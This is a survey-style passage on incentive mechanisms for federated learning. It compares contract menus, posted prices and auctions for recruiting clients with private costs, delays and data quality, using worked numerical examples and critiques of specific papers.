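Clients may differ in speed as well as cost. *Incentive Mechanism Design for Federated Learning with Multi-Dimensional Private Information* (Ding, Fang and Huang, 2020) studies clients that privately know their cost per training example, θ, and the time they need to send an update, t. The server sets one deadline for all clients and offers each type an item that specifies a number of examples per round and a payment.

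A longer deadline admits more clients but leaves time for fewer rounds. If the total training time is T and the deadline is t_max, there are D = T/t_max rounds. The server minimizes

γ₁ · (1/√(B·D) + 1/D) + γ₂ · total payment

where B is the number of examples all clients use in a round. The expression in brackets comes from a convergence bound and stands for the model's loss of accuracy. The weights γ₁ and γ₂ express how much the server cares about accuracy and money.

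To rank the types, Ding and colleagues calculate what the server's cost would be if it hired only one of them. Buying X examples over the whole training costs γ₂θX and leaves an error term of γ₁/√X. Choosing the best X and adding the cost of delay gives

G = γ₁t/T + 1.89 · (γ₁²γ₂θ)^(1/3)

A lower G is better. Doubling the delay doubles the first term, while the cost per example has to rise eightfold to double the second. With the weights in the paper's simulation, G is about 675 times the sum of the delay and the cube root of θ. The table shows the result for the paper's five types and for the uniform contract used for comparison.

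| | Cube root of θ | Delay | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 2.6 | 1.5 | 4.1 |
| Type B | 2.1 | 4.0 | 6.1 |
| Type C | 7.1 | 1.3 | 8.4 |
| Type D | 3.6 | 7.5 | 11.1 |
| Type E | 5.6 | 8.5 | 14.1 |
| Uniform contract | 7.1 | 8.5 | 15.6 |

Type A ranks first, although B is cheaper and C is faster. If the server knows every client's type, it does best to hire only type A and pay exactly A's cost. In this formula, an example from any client improves the model equally, so the server has no reason to buy from a lower-ranked type.

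### Three levels of knowledge

Ding and colleagues compare three cases. In the first, the server knows each client's type. In the second, it knows how many clients there are of each type but not which clients belong to which type. In the third, it knows only the total number of clients and the probability of each type.

If the server knows how many clients there are of each type, it pays no more than it would if it also knew each client's type. It can announce type A's deadline and offer everyone an item that pays exactly type A's cost. Another client could profit from this item only if it could meet the deadline at a lower cost per example, but then it would have ranked above type A. Types B, D and E are too slow and type C's costs are too high, so only type A accepts and nobody earns an information rent.

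The two-type menu included a rent because the server wanted to hire both types. Each client's cost in that case rose with the square of its work, so buying everything from low-cost clients would have been expensive. In this case the cost per example is constant, and type A can supply all the data the server wants.

A server that knows only the probability of each client type is worse off, because there may be no type A clients. If each client has a 20% chance of being type A, the chance that none is type A is 33% with five clients and 0.4% with 25. In the simulation, the server's cost is about 15 times as high when it gets no data as when it trains with type A clients.

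The best menu in this case has no simple formula, so Ding and colleagues propose a two-part menu that offers one item to a chosen group of types and nothing to the rest. The server sets the deadline for the slowest type in the group and bases everyone's payment on the group's highest cost per example, so members with lower costs are paid more than their costs. In the simulation, this menu cost the server only slightly more than the best one, and the gap was smaller when there were many clients.

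The best group may leave out a type that ranks above one of its members. With three clients, the server chose types A, B, D and E. Replacing E with the higher-ranked C would have shortened the deadline from 8.5 to 7.5 but doubled the payment per example for everyone in the group. As the number of clients grows, the server can include fewer types, and with very many clients it again hires only the best type.

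### How much the menu saves

With many clients, the server's cost under the best contract was up to 73.72% lower than under the uniform contract (4.1 against 15.6 in the table). Under the uniform contract, the server waits for the slowest type and pays everyone at type C's cost, the highest of the five. About 60% of the saving comes from the shorter deadline, which a server could set without a menu. Only one item in the best contract involves any work, so the comparison is better evidence for the value of choosing the right offer than for the value of giving clients several to choose from.

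Ding and colleagues also trained a neural network on the CIFAR-10 photographs with 500 clients. The server's cost was up to 45.69% lower than under the uniform contract when clients made 10 local updates per round, and up to 37.37% lower when they made 50. This cost combines the measured loss of accuracy with the payments to clients. They do not report the two separately, so the saving could come largely from lower payments, with little or no improvement in the model.

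Hiring one type of client is safe here only because Ding and colleagues assume that all clients' data is IID. With five equally common types, the best contract leaves out four in five clients. If fast, cheap devices belonged mostly to people in rich cities, a real model might work badly for everyone else, and the formula does not account for this.

The server also has to know how much data each client used. Ding and colleagues assume it does, because the server uses these amounts as weights when it averages the models. But clients normally report the amounts themselves, so a client could claim the payment for a large task and do a small one.

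### Cost and data quality

A menu can sort clients only by traits that affect which item they prefer, which is a serious limit when the server wants to sort them by data quality. In *Contract Design for Adaptive Federated Learning*, Yang, Cui and Cheung consider clients with a private cost per local update and a private contribution level, which measures how much each update improves the model. Each item specifies a number of local updates and a payment.

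They find that the server should hire only the type with the highest ratio of contribution to cost. As with private delay, not knowing each client's type adds nothing to the server's cost if it knows how many clients there are of each type. In their model, the best type has both the lowest cost and the highest contribution level.

However, a client with equally low costs but worse data would also break exactly even on the item meant for the best type, so it would be indifferent between taking and refusing it. If the server paid slightly more to make sure the good clients joined, clients with the same costs but worse data would want to join too. The result therefore depends on indifferent clients doing what the server wants.

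The problem is worse if good data costs more to use, as in the earlier example of medical images. For the same work, any payment high enough to attract the client with careful labels would also attract the one with blurred images. The server would have to check the data or the updates and make the payment depend on the result. Delay doesn't pose this problem, because the server can record when an update arrives.

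Yang and colleagues report that their contract menu balances error and payment better than schemes that hire every client for the same number of updates. They calculate the error from their formula instead of training a model, so the comparison does not test how well the formula predicts accuracy.

### Combining several private costs

If several traits affect only the cost of using data, the server can add them up and order clients by the total. Wu, Ye and colleagues (2021) do this for computing, communication and privacy in *Incentivizing Differentially Private Federated Learning*. Each trait has two possible values, so there are eight types and 64 conditions, which they reduce to one participation condition and seven conditions between neighbouring types.

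They define the privacy cost as proportional to the amount of data multiplied by the privacy parameter ε. The extra cost of one more example is then

computing cost + privacy cost − saving on communication

The saving arises because clients in this model send their update at constant power for whatever time is left in the round after computing, so more time computing means less time transmitting. The saving would disappear on a phone that stops transmitting as soon as it has finished.

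Adding up the costs works because the server sets a single ε for everyone and the items differ only in data and payment. If one client minds computing and another minds losing privacy, but their total costs per example are the same, they get the same item, and the server loses nothing by treating them alike. If the server also varied ε between items, the privacy-conscious client would prefer more noise and the other client would prefer less work, so a single ranking would no longer describe their preferences.

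In simulations, the menu gave the server nearly the payoff it would have earned if it knew every client's costs. The server did worst, and clients did best, in a Stackelberg game where clients shared a fixed reward in proportion to their data. As the number of client types grew, clients' payoffs rose and the server's fell. In one menu, the two client types with the highest costs received the same item because the initial calculation had put their tasks in the wrong order.

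Wu and colleagues calculated these payoffs from a curve fitted to training results on handwritten digits with IID data. They also set the largest useful ε at 50, although an ε of 10 already offers almost no protection. A client's privacy cost may therefore not rise in proportion to ε, even though it does in the formula.

*Joint Participation Incentive and Network Pricing Design for Federated Learning* (Ding, Gao and Huang, 2023) accounts for the price a mobile network operator charges for uploading and the cost of congestion when many clients upload at once. Clients, server and operator all do better if the operator announces its prices before the server designs the menu than if both announce at the same time. The server can then set payments high enough to cover the network charges. In simulations, the server's cost was up to 24.87% lower than with earlier methods.

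### Paying with a better model

Clients that want the model can receive a more accurate one instead of money. Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan (2022), in *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning*, start from the usual practice of giving everyone the full model, which leads to extreme free-riding in their setting. The client with the lowest cost collects as much data as it would alone, and the others collect none because one more example would cost them more than the added accuracy is worth.

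They propose making each client's accuracy depend on its contribution, which they call accuracy shaping. When the server knows a client's cost per example, the rule has three parts:

1. Up to the amount of data the client would collect alone, it receives a model trained only on its own data.
2. Beyond that amount, each further example raises the accuracy it receives by slightly more than the example costs.
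3. Once the rule reaches the accuracy of the model trained on everyone's data, the client receives that model.

The server can threaten clients with a less accurate model, which it would produce by training on only part of the data or by adding noise to the model. If every client responds as expected, all of them receive the full model.

For example, suppose m examples give an accuracy of 1 − 2/√m, perfect accuracy is worth 1 to a client, and each example costs 0.001. The table shows the results for ten identical clients.

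| | Each trains alone | Everyone gets the full model | Accuracy shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples per client | 100 | 10 on average | 261 |
| Examples behind each model | 100 | 100 | about 2,610 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 96% |
| Average payoff per client | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.70 |

Accuracy shaping produces a much better model, but the clients are no better off than if they had trained alone, because collecting more data uses up the whole gain. They would do better under the ordinary scheme, despite the free-riding. Hospitals that set the rules together might therefore reject accuracy shaping, while a regulator that cared mainly about patients might impose it. Karimireddy and colleagues give the example of a government agency that wants makers of self-driving cars to share data, and argue that the benefit goes to the people who use the model.

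Accuracy shaping can also make projects possible that no client could undertake alone. It is still an equilibrium for every client to contribute nothing, because a client has no shared data to gain if nobody else contributes. The server can avoid this outcome by committing to collect some data itself.

Karimireddy and colleagues assume that every example is equally valuable and that the server knows how accuracy depends on the amount of data. They also have clients send their data to the server, which avoids a problem with federated averaging, where clients receive the current model at the start of each round and could keep a late version. To prevent this, the server would have to send some clients worse models during training, which could make their updates less useful.

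### Paying with models when costs are private

If clients can hide their costs, a server that rewards them with model accuracy faces the same trade-off as one that pays money. For clients whose cost is either low or high, Karimireddy and colleagues derive a rule under which low-cost clients receive the full model and may earn an information rent. High-cost clients contribute less than they would if the server knew their costs, and the server has to give them a less accurate model. Otherwise, a low-cost client could get the full model for the same smaller contribution.

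*Paid with Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends this to any number of types. The server knows how many clients there are and the probability of each type, but not how much data it will receive or how good the full model will be. Because it cannot promise a fixed accuracy in advance, it promises each type a share of the full model's value. If a type's share is 80% and the full model turns out to be worth 90, the client receives a model worth 72.

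The best menu resembles a menu of payments. Clients with lower costs contribute at least as much data and receive at least as good a model. The lowest-cost type gets the full model, and the highest-cost type is no better off than if it trained alone. If the server knew everyone's costs, it would give all clients the full model, since copies are free, and require each to contribute until it was no better off than if it trained alone.

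Karimireddy and colleagues maximize the expected amount of data, whereas Wang and colleagues maximize expected accuracy, which can lead to a different menu. The longer version of the paper, *Paid with Models* (2024), gives an example with two clients, each of which is type 1 with probability 0.6 and type 2 otherwise. The amounts required from the two types must add up to 5. Requiring all 5 from type 1 yields the most data on average, but there is a 16% chance that both clients are type 2 and the server gets nothing. If accuracy grows with the square root of the data, the server maximizes expected accuracy by requiring about 4.2 from type 1 and 0.8 from type 2. A server that knows only probabilities therefore has a reason to include the less favourable type, as it also did when cost and delay were private.

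Wang and colleagues calculated menus for clients that value a perfect model at 100. With two types of client, hidden costs reduced the value of the full model most when there were few clients and the two types were about equally likely. When high-cost clients were common, offering everyone the same item was often best, which left low-cost clients with a rent.

With five types and ten clients, the menu sometimes required less data from clients of the lowest-cost type than they would have collected alone, because a larger requirement would have made them choose the contract meant for the neighbouring type. In another case, no type could afford to train a model alone, but all received a reasonably accurate one by sharing the cost.

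In a third case, the costliest type's data cost 500 times as much per unit as the cheapest type's. The costliest type contributed 104.3 units at 0.5 each, about 52.2 in total, and received a model worth 52.2, so it only broke even. Wang and colleagues present the case as evidence that small participants can still gain from working with dominant ones. This type did get a model it could not have afforded to train alone, but the cheaper types and the server took the whole net gain.

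## Choosing an approach from what the server knows

Prices, auctions and menus suit servers with different information. The table lists two kinds of price and two kinds of auction because each kind requires the server to know different things.

| | What the server must know about costs | Clients needed | Messages | Who keeps the surplus | Deviations it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate price for each client | Each client's cost | One or more | One offer per client | Server and clients share it | None; clients gain by exaggerating their costs |
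| One price for all | Neither individual costs nor their distribution, though the distribution helps | One or more | One announcement | Server and clients share it, and some is lost | False cost reports, because clients make no reports |
| Contract menu | The distribution | One or more | One announcement, one choice per client | Mostly the server; cheaper clients earn a rent | Choosing an item meant for another type |
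| Truthful auction | Neither | More than there are places | One announcement, one bid and one result per candidate | The winners if few clients bid, the server if many do | Misreporting costs |
| First-price auction | Neither, but clients need the distribution | More than there are places | One announcement, one bid and one result per candidate | The winners if few clients bid, the server if many do | None; clients bid above their costs |

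The number of messages rarely matters much, because a bid takes a few bytes and a model takes megabytes. Waiting for bids can matter more, because FMore holds an auction before every round, whereas a price or menu can stay fixed throughout training. If 100 candidates bid in each of 500 rounds, they submit 50,000 bids.

None of these schemes stops a client from skipping the training or overstating the quality of its data. Prices and menus resist collusion because a client's payment does not depend on what other clients do, but they lose this advantage if the server adjusts its offers as it learns how clients respond.

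Tu and colleagues list truthfulness, individual rationality, payments within the budget, fast computation and fairness as the properties of a good scheme. A scheme can have most of these properties and still be a poor choice for the server. In the numerical example, a price of 5 gives clients nothing to lie about, never leaves them with a loss and needs no computation, but it brings the server much less than a menu does.

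The two auctions often cost the server the same. *Optimal Auction Design* (Myerson, 1981) proved that a seller's expected income depends only on who wins in each case and on what the least eager bidder earns, and the same holds for a buyer's expected payment. With one place and ten clients whose costs are spread evenly between 0 and 10, the server pays 1.82 on average in either auction.

That result assumes the lowest-cost client wins, which a first-price auction does not ensure when clients differ in more than their costs. *At What Cost?* (2026) shows that a first-price procurement auction has no guarantee of efficiency if bids have no upper limit. In its examples, the winner's expected cost approaches the average cost of all the bidders, the same as if the server picked a bidder at random. The proposed remedy is a random "phantom" bid that clients have to beat, which the server can set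 knowing only the range of possible costs.

### How the three approaches relate

The three approaches are much closer in economic theory than in surveys, which usually treat them as separate. For example, *Decentral and Incentivized Federated Learning Frameworks* (Witt, Heyer and colleagues, 2022) places Stackelberg games and contracts under game theory and puts auctions in a separate category.

Offering a menu is also a leader's move, because the server commits to the menu before clients respond. The server finds the best menu by backward induction, as it does with a price. A price of 5 per unit is also a menu, one that pays 5q for each quantity q. By posting a price, the server limits itself to menus in which payment is proportional to work.

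Relaxing that limit slightly can greatly increase the server's gain. Suppose the server in the numerical example pays 7.50 per unit, but only for work beyond the first 0.94 units. High-cost clients (c = 2) then just break even, and the server gains an average of 14.06 per client, compared with 9.38 at the best ordinary price and 16.67 with the best menu.

The taxation principle explains why a server dealing with one client needs to consider only menus. Whatever the server asks, the client's answers determine an amount of work and a payment. If two answers led to the same work but different payments, the client would always give the better-paid one. The scheme is therefore equivalent to a menu that lists amounts of work with one payment for each.

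The principle also covers auctions. *Computational Efficiency Requires Simple Taxation* (2016) explains that in a truthful auction, each client in effect chooses from a menu that depends on the other clients' bids but not on its own. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) shows that a scheme in which clients report their types is truthful exactly when each client receives its best item from such a menu.

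In the second-score auction described earlier, a client can supply any quantity q for a payment of

10q − s

where s is its rival's score. The server thus offers a price of 10 per unit, the full value of the work, and charges an entry fee that the rival's bid determines. The fee is 12.5 if the rival has a high cost and 25 if it has a low cost. Because the price per unit equals the value of a unit, the winner chooses the efficient quantity.

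By Myerson's revelation principle, for any equilibrium of any scheme, there is an equivalent scheme in which clients report their costs and do best by telling the truth. In the new scheme, the server asks each client for its cost, works out what that client would have done in the original scheme, and does it on the client's behalf. If a client could gain by lying, it could also have gained by changing its behaviour in the original scheme, so that behaviour would not have been an equilibrium.

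Economists can therefore find the best scheme of any kind by searching only among truthful ones. In the numerical example, no scheme can bring in more than 16.67 on average from a single client whose cost the server does not know, so bargaining over several rounds would not help.

However, the equivalent scheme may need more information. *Strategically Analogous Mechanisms* (2026) points out that the rules of a first-price auction stay the same whatever the distribution of costs, while the rules of its truthful counterpart depend on it. The server would have to know the distribution to bid for clients as they would have bid themselves, whereas in the first-price auction only the clients need to know it.

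### The example side by side

The table gives the results of the numerical example, in which c is 1 or 2 with equal probability. In every case the server uses at most one client. The last column shows how much less the server and clients gain together than they would if the server knew every candidate's cost.

| | Candidates | Server's gain | Clients' profit | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of 5 per unit | 1 | 9.38 | 4.69 | 4.69 |
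| Menu | 1 | 16.67 | 1.39 | 0.69 |
| Second-score auction | 2 | 15.63 | 6.25 | 0 |
| Second-score auction | 3 | 18.75 | 4.69 | 0 |
| Auction that uses the cost distribution | 2 | 20.83 | 0.69 | 0.35 |

Part of the three-bidder auction's advantage over the menu comes from having more candidates, which raises the chance of finding a low-cost client. The table therefore does not show that the auction is a better scheme. A server with two clients and room for both would gain 33.33 by offering each the menu, about twice what it would gain by making them compete for one place.

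The auction in the last row ranks clients by virtual cost, which is 1 for low-cost clients and 3 for high-cost ones. It buys 5 units from a low-cost client if there is one and 1.67 units otherwise. A low-cost client that beats a high-cost one receives 26.39, which includes a profit of 1.39. The server has to leave it that much because, by pretending to have a high cost, the client would tie with its rival, win half the time and make 2.78 when it won. In the ordinary second-score auction, the same client receives 37.50 and makes a profit of 12.50.

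The server can also get 20.83 without an auction. It first offers one client 25 for 5 units, or slightly more to avoid a tie. If that client refuses, the server offers the full menu to the second client. Half the time the first client accepts and the server gains 25. Otherwise it gains 16.67 on average from the second, for an overall average of 20.83. This works only if the first client believes that the server won't come back with a better offer.

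*Prophet Inequalities for Cost Minimization* (2022) applies such take-it-or-leave-it offers to sellers who arrive one at a time. The buyer again uses virtual costs to keep its payments low, so it has to know the cost distribution.

A server that uses the distribution of clients' costs may reject the client with the lowest cost. Suppose phones' costs are spread evenly between 0 and 10 and hospitals' between 4 and 10, and their data is equally valuable. A phone with a cost of 5 has a virtual cost of 10, while a hospital with a cost of 6 has a virtual cost of 8, so the server chooses the hospital. Favouring hospitals discourages phones with very low costs from reporting higher ones.

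### Extra clients or better information

With two candidates, knowing the distribution raises the server's payoff from 15.63 to 20.83, a gain of 5.21. The server could also look for more candidates. With four, the ordinary second-score auction yields 21.09, slightly more than the best possible auction with two.

Bulow and Klemperer (1996), in *Auctions Versus Negotiations*, proved that under certain conditions, a seller who holds a simple auction with one extra bidder earns more than a seller who knows the distribution of bidders' values and uses the best possible scheme without that bidder. They conclude that attracting bidders is often a better use of effort than gathering the information needed to design the best scheme.

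Their simplest example also works for a buyer. Suppose a fixed task is worth 10 to the server, and clients' costs are spread evenly between 0 and 10. With one client, the server's best offer is 5, which half of all clients would accept, so it gains 2.50 on average. With two clients, a truthful auction pays the winner the other client's cost, which averages 6.67. The server then gains 3.33 on average, without needing to know how costs are distributed.

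Their theorem does not cover tasks that clients can do in part, or costs that take only two values, so the shared example does not contradict it, even though the auction with two bidders brings in less (15.63) than the menu for one client (16.67). The auction brings in less because it pays a low-cost client enough to discourage the client from claiming any cost up to 2, although no client has a cost between 1 and 2. If costs were spread evenly from 1 to 2, the auction with two bidders would bring in 15.34 and the best menu for one client 13.73.

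The theorem also requires extra bidders to be serious, meaning that the work never costs them more than it is worth to the server. In the simple example with costs from 0 to 10, an extra client that might be too expensive is worth having only if it has at least a 75% chance of being serious. A server with K places needs K extra clients, so a server that wants five hospitals would have to find five more.

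Clients must also be alike apart from their costs, which is often not the case with non-IID data.

In a later paper, Bulow and Klemperer consider bidders who must spend money before they can enter. Dealing with them one at a time is then more efficient, because later bidders can use information from earlier bids when deciding whether to enter. The seller also earns more this way if it captures enough of the saving. A hospital that needs weeks of legal review before it can bid might reasonably stay out of an open auction with twenty other bidders.

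### Errors in the server's estimates

The menu's advantage over a price depends on the server's cost estimates. The table shows what happens if the server keeps a price or menu designed for the original example but clients' actual costs differ. The auction is the ordinary second-score auction with two bidders, which uses no estimate of costs.

| Actual costs | Price of 5 | Menu | Auction |
|---|---|---|---|
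| As the server expects | 9.38 | 16.67 | 15.63 |
| Only 10% of clients have low costs | 6.88 | 12.22 | 12.63 |
| The high cost is 2.2 instead of 2 | 9.09 | 11.11 | 14.77 |
| Both of these errors | 6.36 | 2.22 | 11.50 |
| Both costs are 10% higher | 8.52 | 5.56 | 14.20 |

The server loses little if it misjudges how common each type is. If 10% of clients have low costs instead of the assumed 50%, the menu yields 12.22, while the best menu for that population would yield 13.16. All clients still choose the item meant for them, and the server loses only because it buys too little from high-cost clients.

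Misjudging the costs themselves is more serious. If the high cost is 2.2, all high-cost clients refuse and the server's gain falls to 11.11. If both costs are 10% higher than expected, low-cost clients also switch to the smaller item, and the menu does worse than the simple price. At a fixed price, clients with higher costs just do a little less.

The server could add a safety margin by paying high-cost clients enough to cover a c of 2.2 and raising the payment for the larger item by the same amount. This costs 0.56 per client and prevents a loss of 5.56 if the high cost is 2.2, so it is worthwhile if the chance of that exceeds 10%.

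Auctions that use the distribution are less fragile in one respect. Myerson notes that bidders still do best by bidding truthfully if the seller has the wrong distribution, because the payment formula compares bids and does not contain the distribution directly. If only 10% of clients have low costs, the two-candidate auction designed for 50% still brings in 13.50, more than the ordinary auction's 12.63. But clients whose costs are outside the range the server planned for may refuse, as they do with a menu.

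### A server with no information about costs

*Procurement without Priors* (Bergemann, Heumann and Morris, 2025) examines what a buyer can guarantee itself if it knows the value of the work but nothing about the supplier's costs. It proposes paying the supplier a constant share of that value.

In the numerical example, the best share is one half, which is a price of 5. Whatever c is, this price brings the server half of what it would gain if it knew c, and no other payment rule can guarantee a larger fraction. A server that does not know the distribution therefore has good reason to post a simple price. A server that knows the distribution can gain 7.29 more per client by using it to design a menu.

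The guarantee of one half relies on costs that rise with the square of the work. If training cost a constant 7 per unit up to some limit, a client would supply nothing at a price of 5, even though each unit is worth 10.

With diminishing returns, a server can get a guarantee for a much wider range of costs. Suppose the value of training grows with the square root of its amount, and each further unit costs the client at least as much as the last. Bergemann and colleagues' formula then implies that a server paying about 41% of the value keeps at least 41% of what it could gain with full information. The server still has to know the value of the training, which is hard to forecast.

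### Claims that hold only under some conditions

Stackelberg methods can handle more than one private trait, although *A Contract Theory based Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning* (2021) describes them as limited to one. In *IMFL-AIGC*, by Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), clients privately know both their data quality and their cost per example, and the server knows only how these traits are distributed. The server posts one rate per example and pays each client a fraction of it that depends on data quality. Clients may also pay for AI-generated examples to fill gaps in their data.

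A client that trains on its own data joins if the posted rate is at least its cost divided by its quality fraction. A client with a cost of 2 and a fraction of one half joins at a rate of 4, and so does a client with a cost of 4 and perfect data. The server can predict participation from the distribution of this ratio. A single rate can sort clients by only one number, but that number can combine several traits, as the total cost per example does in the menu by Wu and colleagues. The server must also measure data quality before it pays, and Huang and colleagues suggest doing so from the updates clients send in the first round.

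If the server knows the distribution, the best contract menu is never worse for it than the best Stackelberg price per unit, because a menu can include every offer that such a price makes and many others. With wrong estimates the menu can be much worse, as the last two rows of the error table show, so the common claim that contracts always beat Stackelberg games is wrong. *Federated Learning in Mobile Edge Networks* (2019) reports a higher profit for the server under a contract and attributes this to clients being able to maximize their own payoffs in a Stackelberg game, but clients also do this when they choose from a menu.

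A scheme's label is an unreliable guide to what the server must know and what clients report, so a designer should check both directly. *Regulating Clients' Noise Adding in Federated Learning without Verification* (2023) calls its scheme pricing, but the server asks clients to report their types and uses a known distribution to reward truthful reports. *Carpe Diem* (2025) uses a contract menu whose items specify when a client joins as well as how much effort it makes, because early participation is worth more.

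An auction also doesn't always find better clients. *Optimal Procurement Design* (2025) studies sellers whose cost depends on their quality, as with the carefully labelled and blurred medical images in the first example. Suppose the careful images are worth €12 to the server and cost the client €5, while the blurred ones are worth €2 and cost €1, and both kinds of client are equally common. An auction between two clients with a maximum payment of €5 leaves the server with an average of €0.50 after payment, because the client with blurred images wins whenever the two differ. Offering €5 to one client at random leaves it with an average of €2.

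Clients do not always earn a rent from private information. Ding and colleagues found no rent when the server knew how many clients of each type there were. Myerson gives another exception, for bidders whose values are correlated. In his example, two buyers each value an object at 10 or 100, and their values are more likely to match than to differ. The seller makes anyone who reports a value of 10 accept a side bet: pay 30 if the other buyer reports 100, and receive 15 if the other reports 10. A buyer who values the object at 10 breaks even on average, but one who values it at 100 and reports 10 expects to lose 15, which cancels the gain from lying.

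Clients' costs may be correlated too, but few phone owners would accept a scheme that might require them to pay the server. In Myerson's example, both buyers claiming the low value is also an equilibrium, although he shows that other side bets can avoid this.

### Decision rules

The choice depends first on what the server knows about costs, and then on whether it has more willing clients than it can use.

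- If the server knows each client's cost, it should offer each one a package of work at a payment just above that cost. This fails if the cost figures come from the clients themselves, or if they cover electricity and staff but leave out privacy and inconvenience.
- If it knows only the distribution of costs and can use most of the clients, it should offer a menu with a safety margin in the payments. This fails if costs lie outside the range it planned for, or if better data costs more to supply and the server cannot check quality. It can also fail if small tasks for high-cost clients leave too little training on unusual data.
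- If it does not know the distribution but has clearly more suitable candidates than places, it should hold a truthful auction with a maximum payment. This fails if clients collude, if one of them has data that nobody else can replace, or if the cheapest clients have the worst data.
- If it knows the distribution and also has spare candidates, it should rank bids by virtual cost or make offers to one client at a time. Sequential offers are better when preparing a bid is expensive. They fail if clients expect a refusal to bring a better offer.
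- If it has neither information about costs nor enough candidates for an auction, it should post a price based on a share of the value of the work. This fails if it misjudges that value, or if costs are nearly proportional to the work, since a slightly low price then attracts nobody.

A server can start with a posted price, use clients' responses to estimate the distribution, and offer a menu later. Like other price experiments, this works better when the clients are phones than when they are hospitals.

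## Spreading the budget over rounds and keeping clients

A payment rule that works well in one round can work badly when the server repeats it hundreds of times. If costs stay the same in the auction for three places, the clients with costs of 2, 3 and 5 win every round, and the model never trains on the data of those with costs of 6 and 9. The losers may get tired of bidding for nothing and leave. If the client with a cost of 6 leaves, the fourth-lowest bid becomes 9 and the server pays 27 per round instead of 18. If both leave, there is no losing bid to set the price.

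Clients' costs and availability also change. A hospital's computers, for example, may be busy for weeks. A price or menu fixed before the first round can become outdated, whereas a new auction in every round keeps up with such changes.

Repeated rounds also give clients a reason to bid above their costs. Suppose the server uses first-round bids to set a lower maximum payment for later rounds. A client with a cost of 2 that honestly bids 2 in the first round could then make almost no profit for the rest of training, so it does better to bid high from the start. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

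### An auction that takes past rounds into account

*Long-Term Client Selection for Federated Learning with Non-IID Data* proposes an auction for smart vehicles that changes what it rewards as training proceeds. Each client first reports how many examples it holds of each class, such as each kind of traffic sign. The server keeps a running total of the training done on each class and subtracts each total from the largest to find the gap. If the totals for three classes are 10,000, 4,000 and 1,000, the gaps are 0, 6,000 and 9,000.

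Before each round, the server gives every client a score, which is the sum over classes of

u · d · l · 0.95^v

where d is the number of examples the client holds in the class, l is its number of local training steps, and v is the number of rounds in which the server has already selected it. The value per example, u, is highest when the client holds about as much of the class as the server wants, and the server wants more where the gap is larger. The last factor is a discount for past selection. After ten rounds of training, a client's score is only 60% of what it would otherwise be, which gives clients with little data a chance.

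The server selects the group of clients with the highest total score minus energy costs and pays them according to the VCG rule. Winners pay a deposit before training and receive a fixed reward afterwards, so a client that drops out midway loses money.

The proof of truthfulness covers each round separately. Over several rounds, the discount can make it profitable for a client to lose on purpose. Suppose two clients with costs of 2 and 5 compete for one place in each of two rounds. Both start with a score of 10, and each win halves the winner's score. If both bid honestly, the cheaper client wins the first round with a profit of 3 and loses the second. If the cheaper client loses the first round on purpose, its rival's score falls to 5, and the cheaper client wins the second round with a profit of 8. With a discount of 5% per win, it would earn more by being honest in this example, but the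 discount grows with every win.

Clients could also lie about their data. The paper warns that clients can learn how the server judges data by dealing with it repeatedly, but argues that they cannot exploit this because they do not know the current gaps. However, claiming to hold extra classes generally raises a client's score under the scoring formula, whatever the gaps are, and a higher score raises its payment.

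The researchers simulated 100 clients, and the server selected ten per round. For traffic signs, they simulated 20 clients, and the server selected four per round. The table shows final accuracy on the more irregular of two non-IID splits.

| Data | Long-term auction | Same auction without the discount | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 97.2% | 97.0% | 92.4% |
| Images of clothing | 83.5% | 83.4% | 79.6% |
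| Colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 56.7% | 51.1% | 54.5% |
| Traffic signs | 81.5% | 81.3% | 73.5% |

On digits, the auction reached 90% accuracy after 9 rounds and random selection after 25. The discount mattered most on CIFAR-10, where the auction without it did worse than random selection. It learned faster at first, reaching 45% accuracy after 10 rounds instead of 16, but then levelled off because it rarely selected clients with little data. On the other split, the auction without the discount was slightly ahead on three of the four datasets.

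These results show the value of balancing classes over time, but they don't show whether the auction keeps clients honest or willing to stay, because no simulated client lied, held back or left.

### Dividing a budget between rounds

A server with a fixed budget for all of training must also decide how much to spend in each round. *BARA* (2023) describes a method that searches for the best number of clients per round during training. The server hires random numbers of clients for the first 40 rounds, then uses the results to choose one number. The final model was more accurate than with other ways of dividing the budget, and the method also improved two existing reverse auctions. Its drawback is that it experiments at the start, when mistakes may do the most harm.

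Hiring more clients in the same round raises the price of each. Yashwanth and colleagues calculate by how much for ten clients with equally good data, whose bids fall evenly between 0.5 and 1.5. If the server pays each winner the lowest losing bid, n clients cost on average

n · (0.5 + (n + 1)/11)

Five clients cost 5.23 per round and nine cost 12.68, so 1.8 times as many clients cost 2.4 times as much. The server cannot hire all ten this way, because no losing bid would remain to set the price. Since cost rises faster than the number of clients, spending the same amount each round buys the most training for a given budget. A server should spend unevenly only if some rounds are worth more than others.

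### Why early rounds may be worth more

Experiments have found that neural networks have critical learning periods, early stages of training when poor data or low participation does harm that later training cannot undo. The term comes from biology, where one example is that barn owls raised with mismatched sight and hearing cannot locate things properly as adults. The cause in neural networks is still unclear, but researchers suspect the depth of the network and the structure of the data.

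The contract menu in *Carpe Diem* pays clients more for joining during this period. Each item specifies an effort e, a joining round t and a payment:

payment = salary + θ · h(t) · e

Here θ is the client's capability, which the server cannot observe, and h(t) is a bonus rate. The rate is 1 + b/ln(2t) during the critical period and 1 afterwards, where b sets the size of the early bonus. If b = 1, the rate is 2.44 in round 1, 1.72 in round 2 and 1.33 in round 10.

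A client's cost rises with the square of its effort, so its optimal effort is proportional to the bonus rate. In this example, a client works 2.44 times as hard in round 1 as it would after the critical period, and its bonus is about six times as large. In the best menu, more capable clients join no later than others, do more work and earn more. To judge when the critical period is over, the server tracks the size of clients' gradients and counts a round as critical if this measure has grown by at least 1% since the previous round.

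Oddly, a higher salary leaves a client worse off in this model, because the time the client gives up is assumed to cost it a fixed multiple of its salary (three times in the simulations). The server could subtract the lowest salary from every salary without changing any client's choice, which would make the menu cheaper and leave the clients better off.

In a simulation with 15 clients and 25 rounds, of which the first ten were critical, the server's total payoff was about 7.2% higher than with a menu that ignored timing and 23.1% higher than with a fixed price per unit of effort. But the formula for the server's payoff also contains h(t), so the simulation assumes that early effort is worth more.

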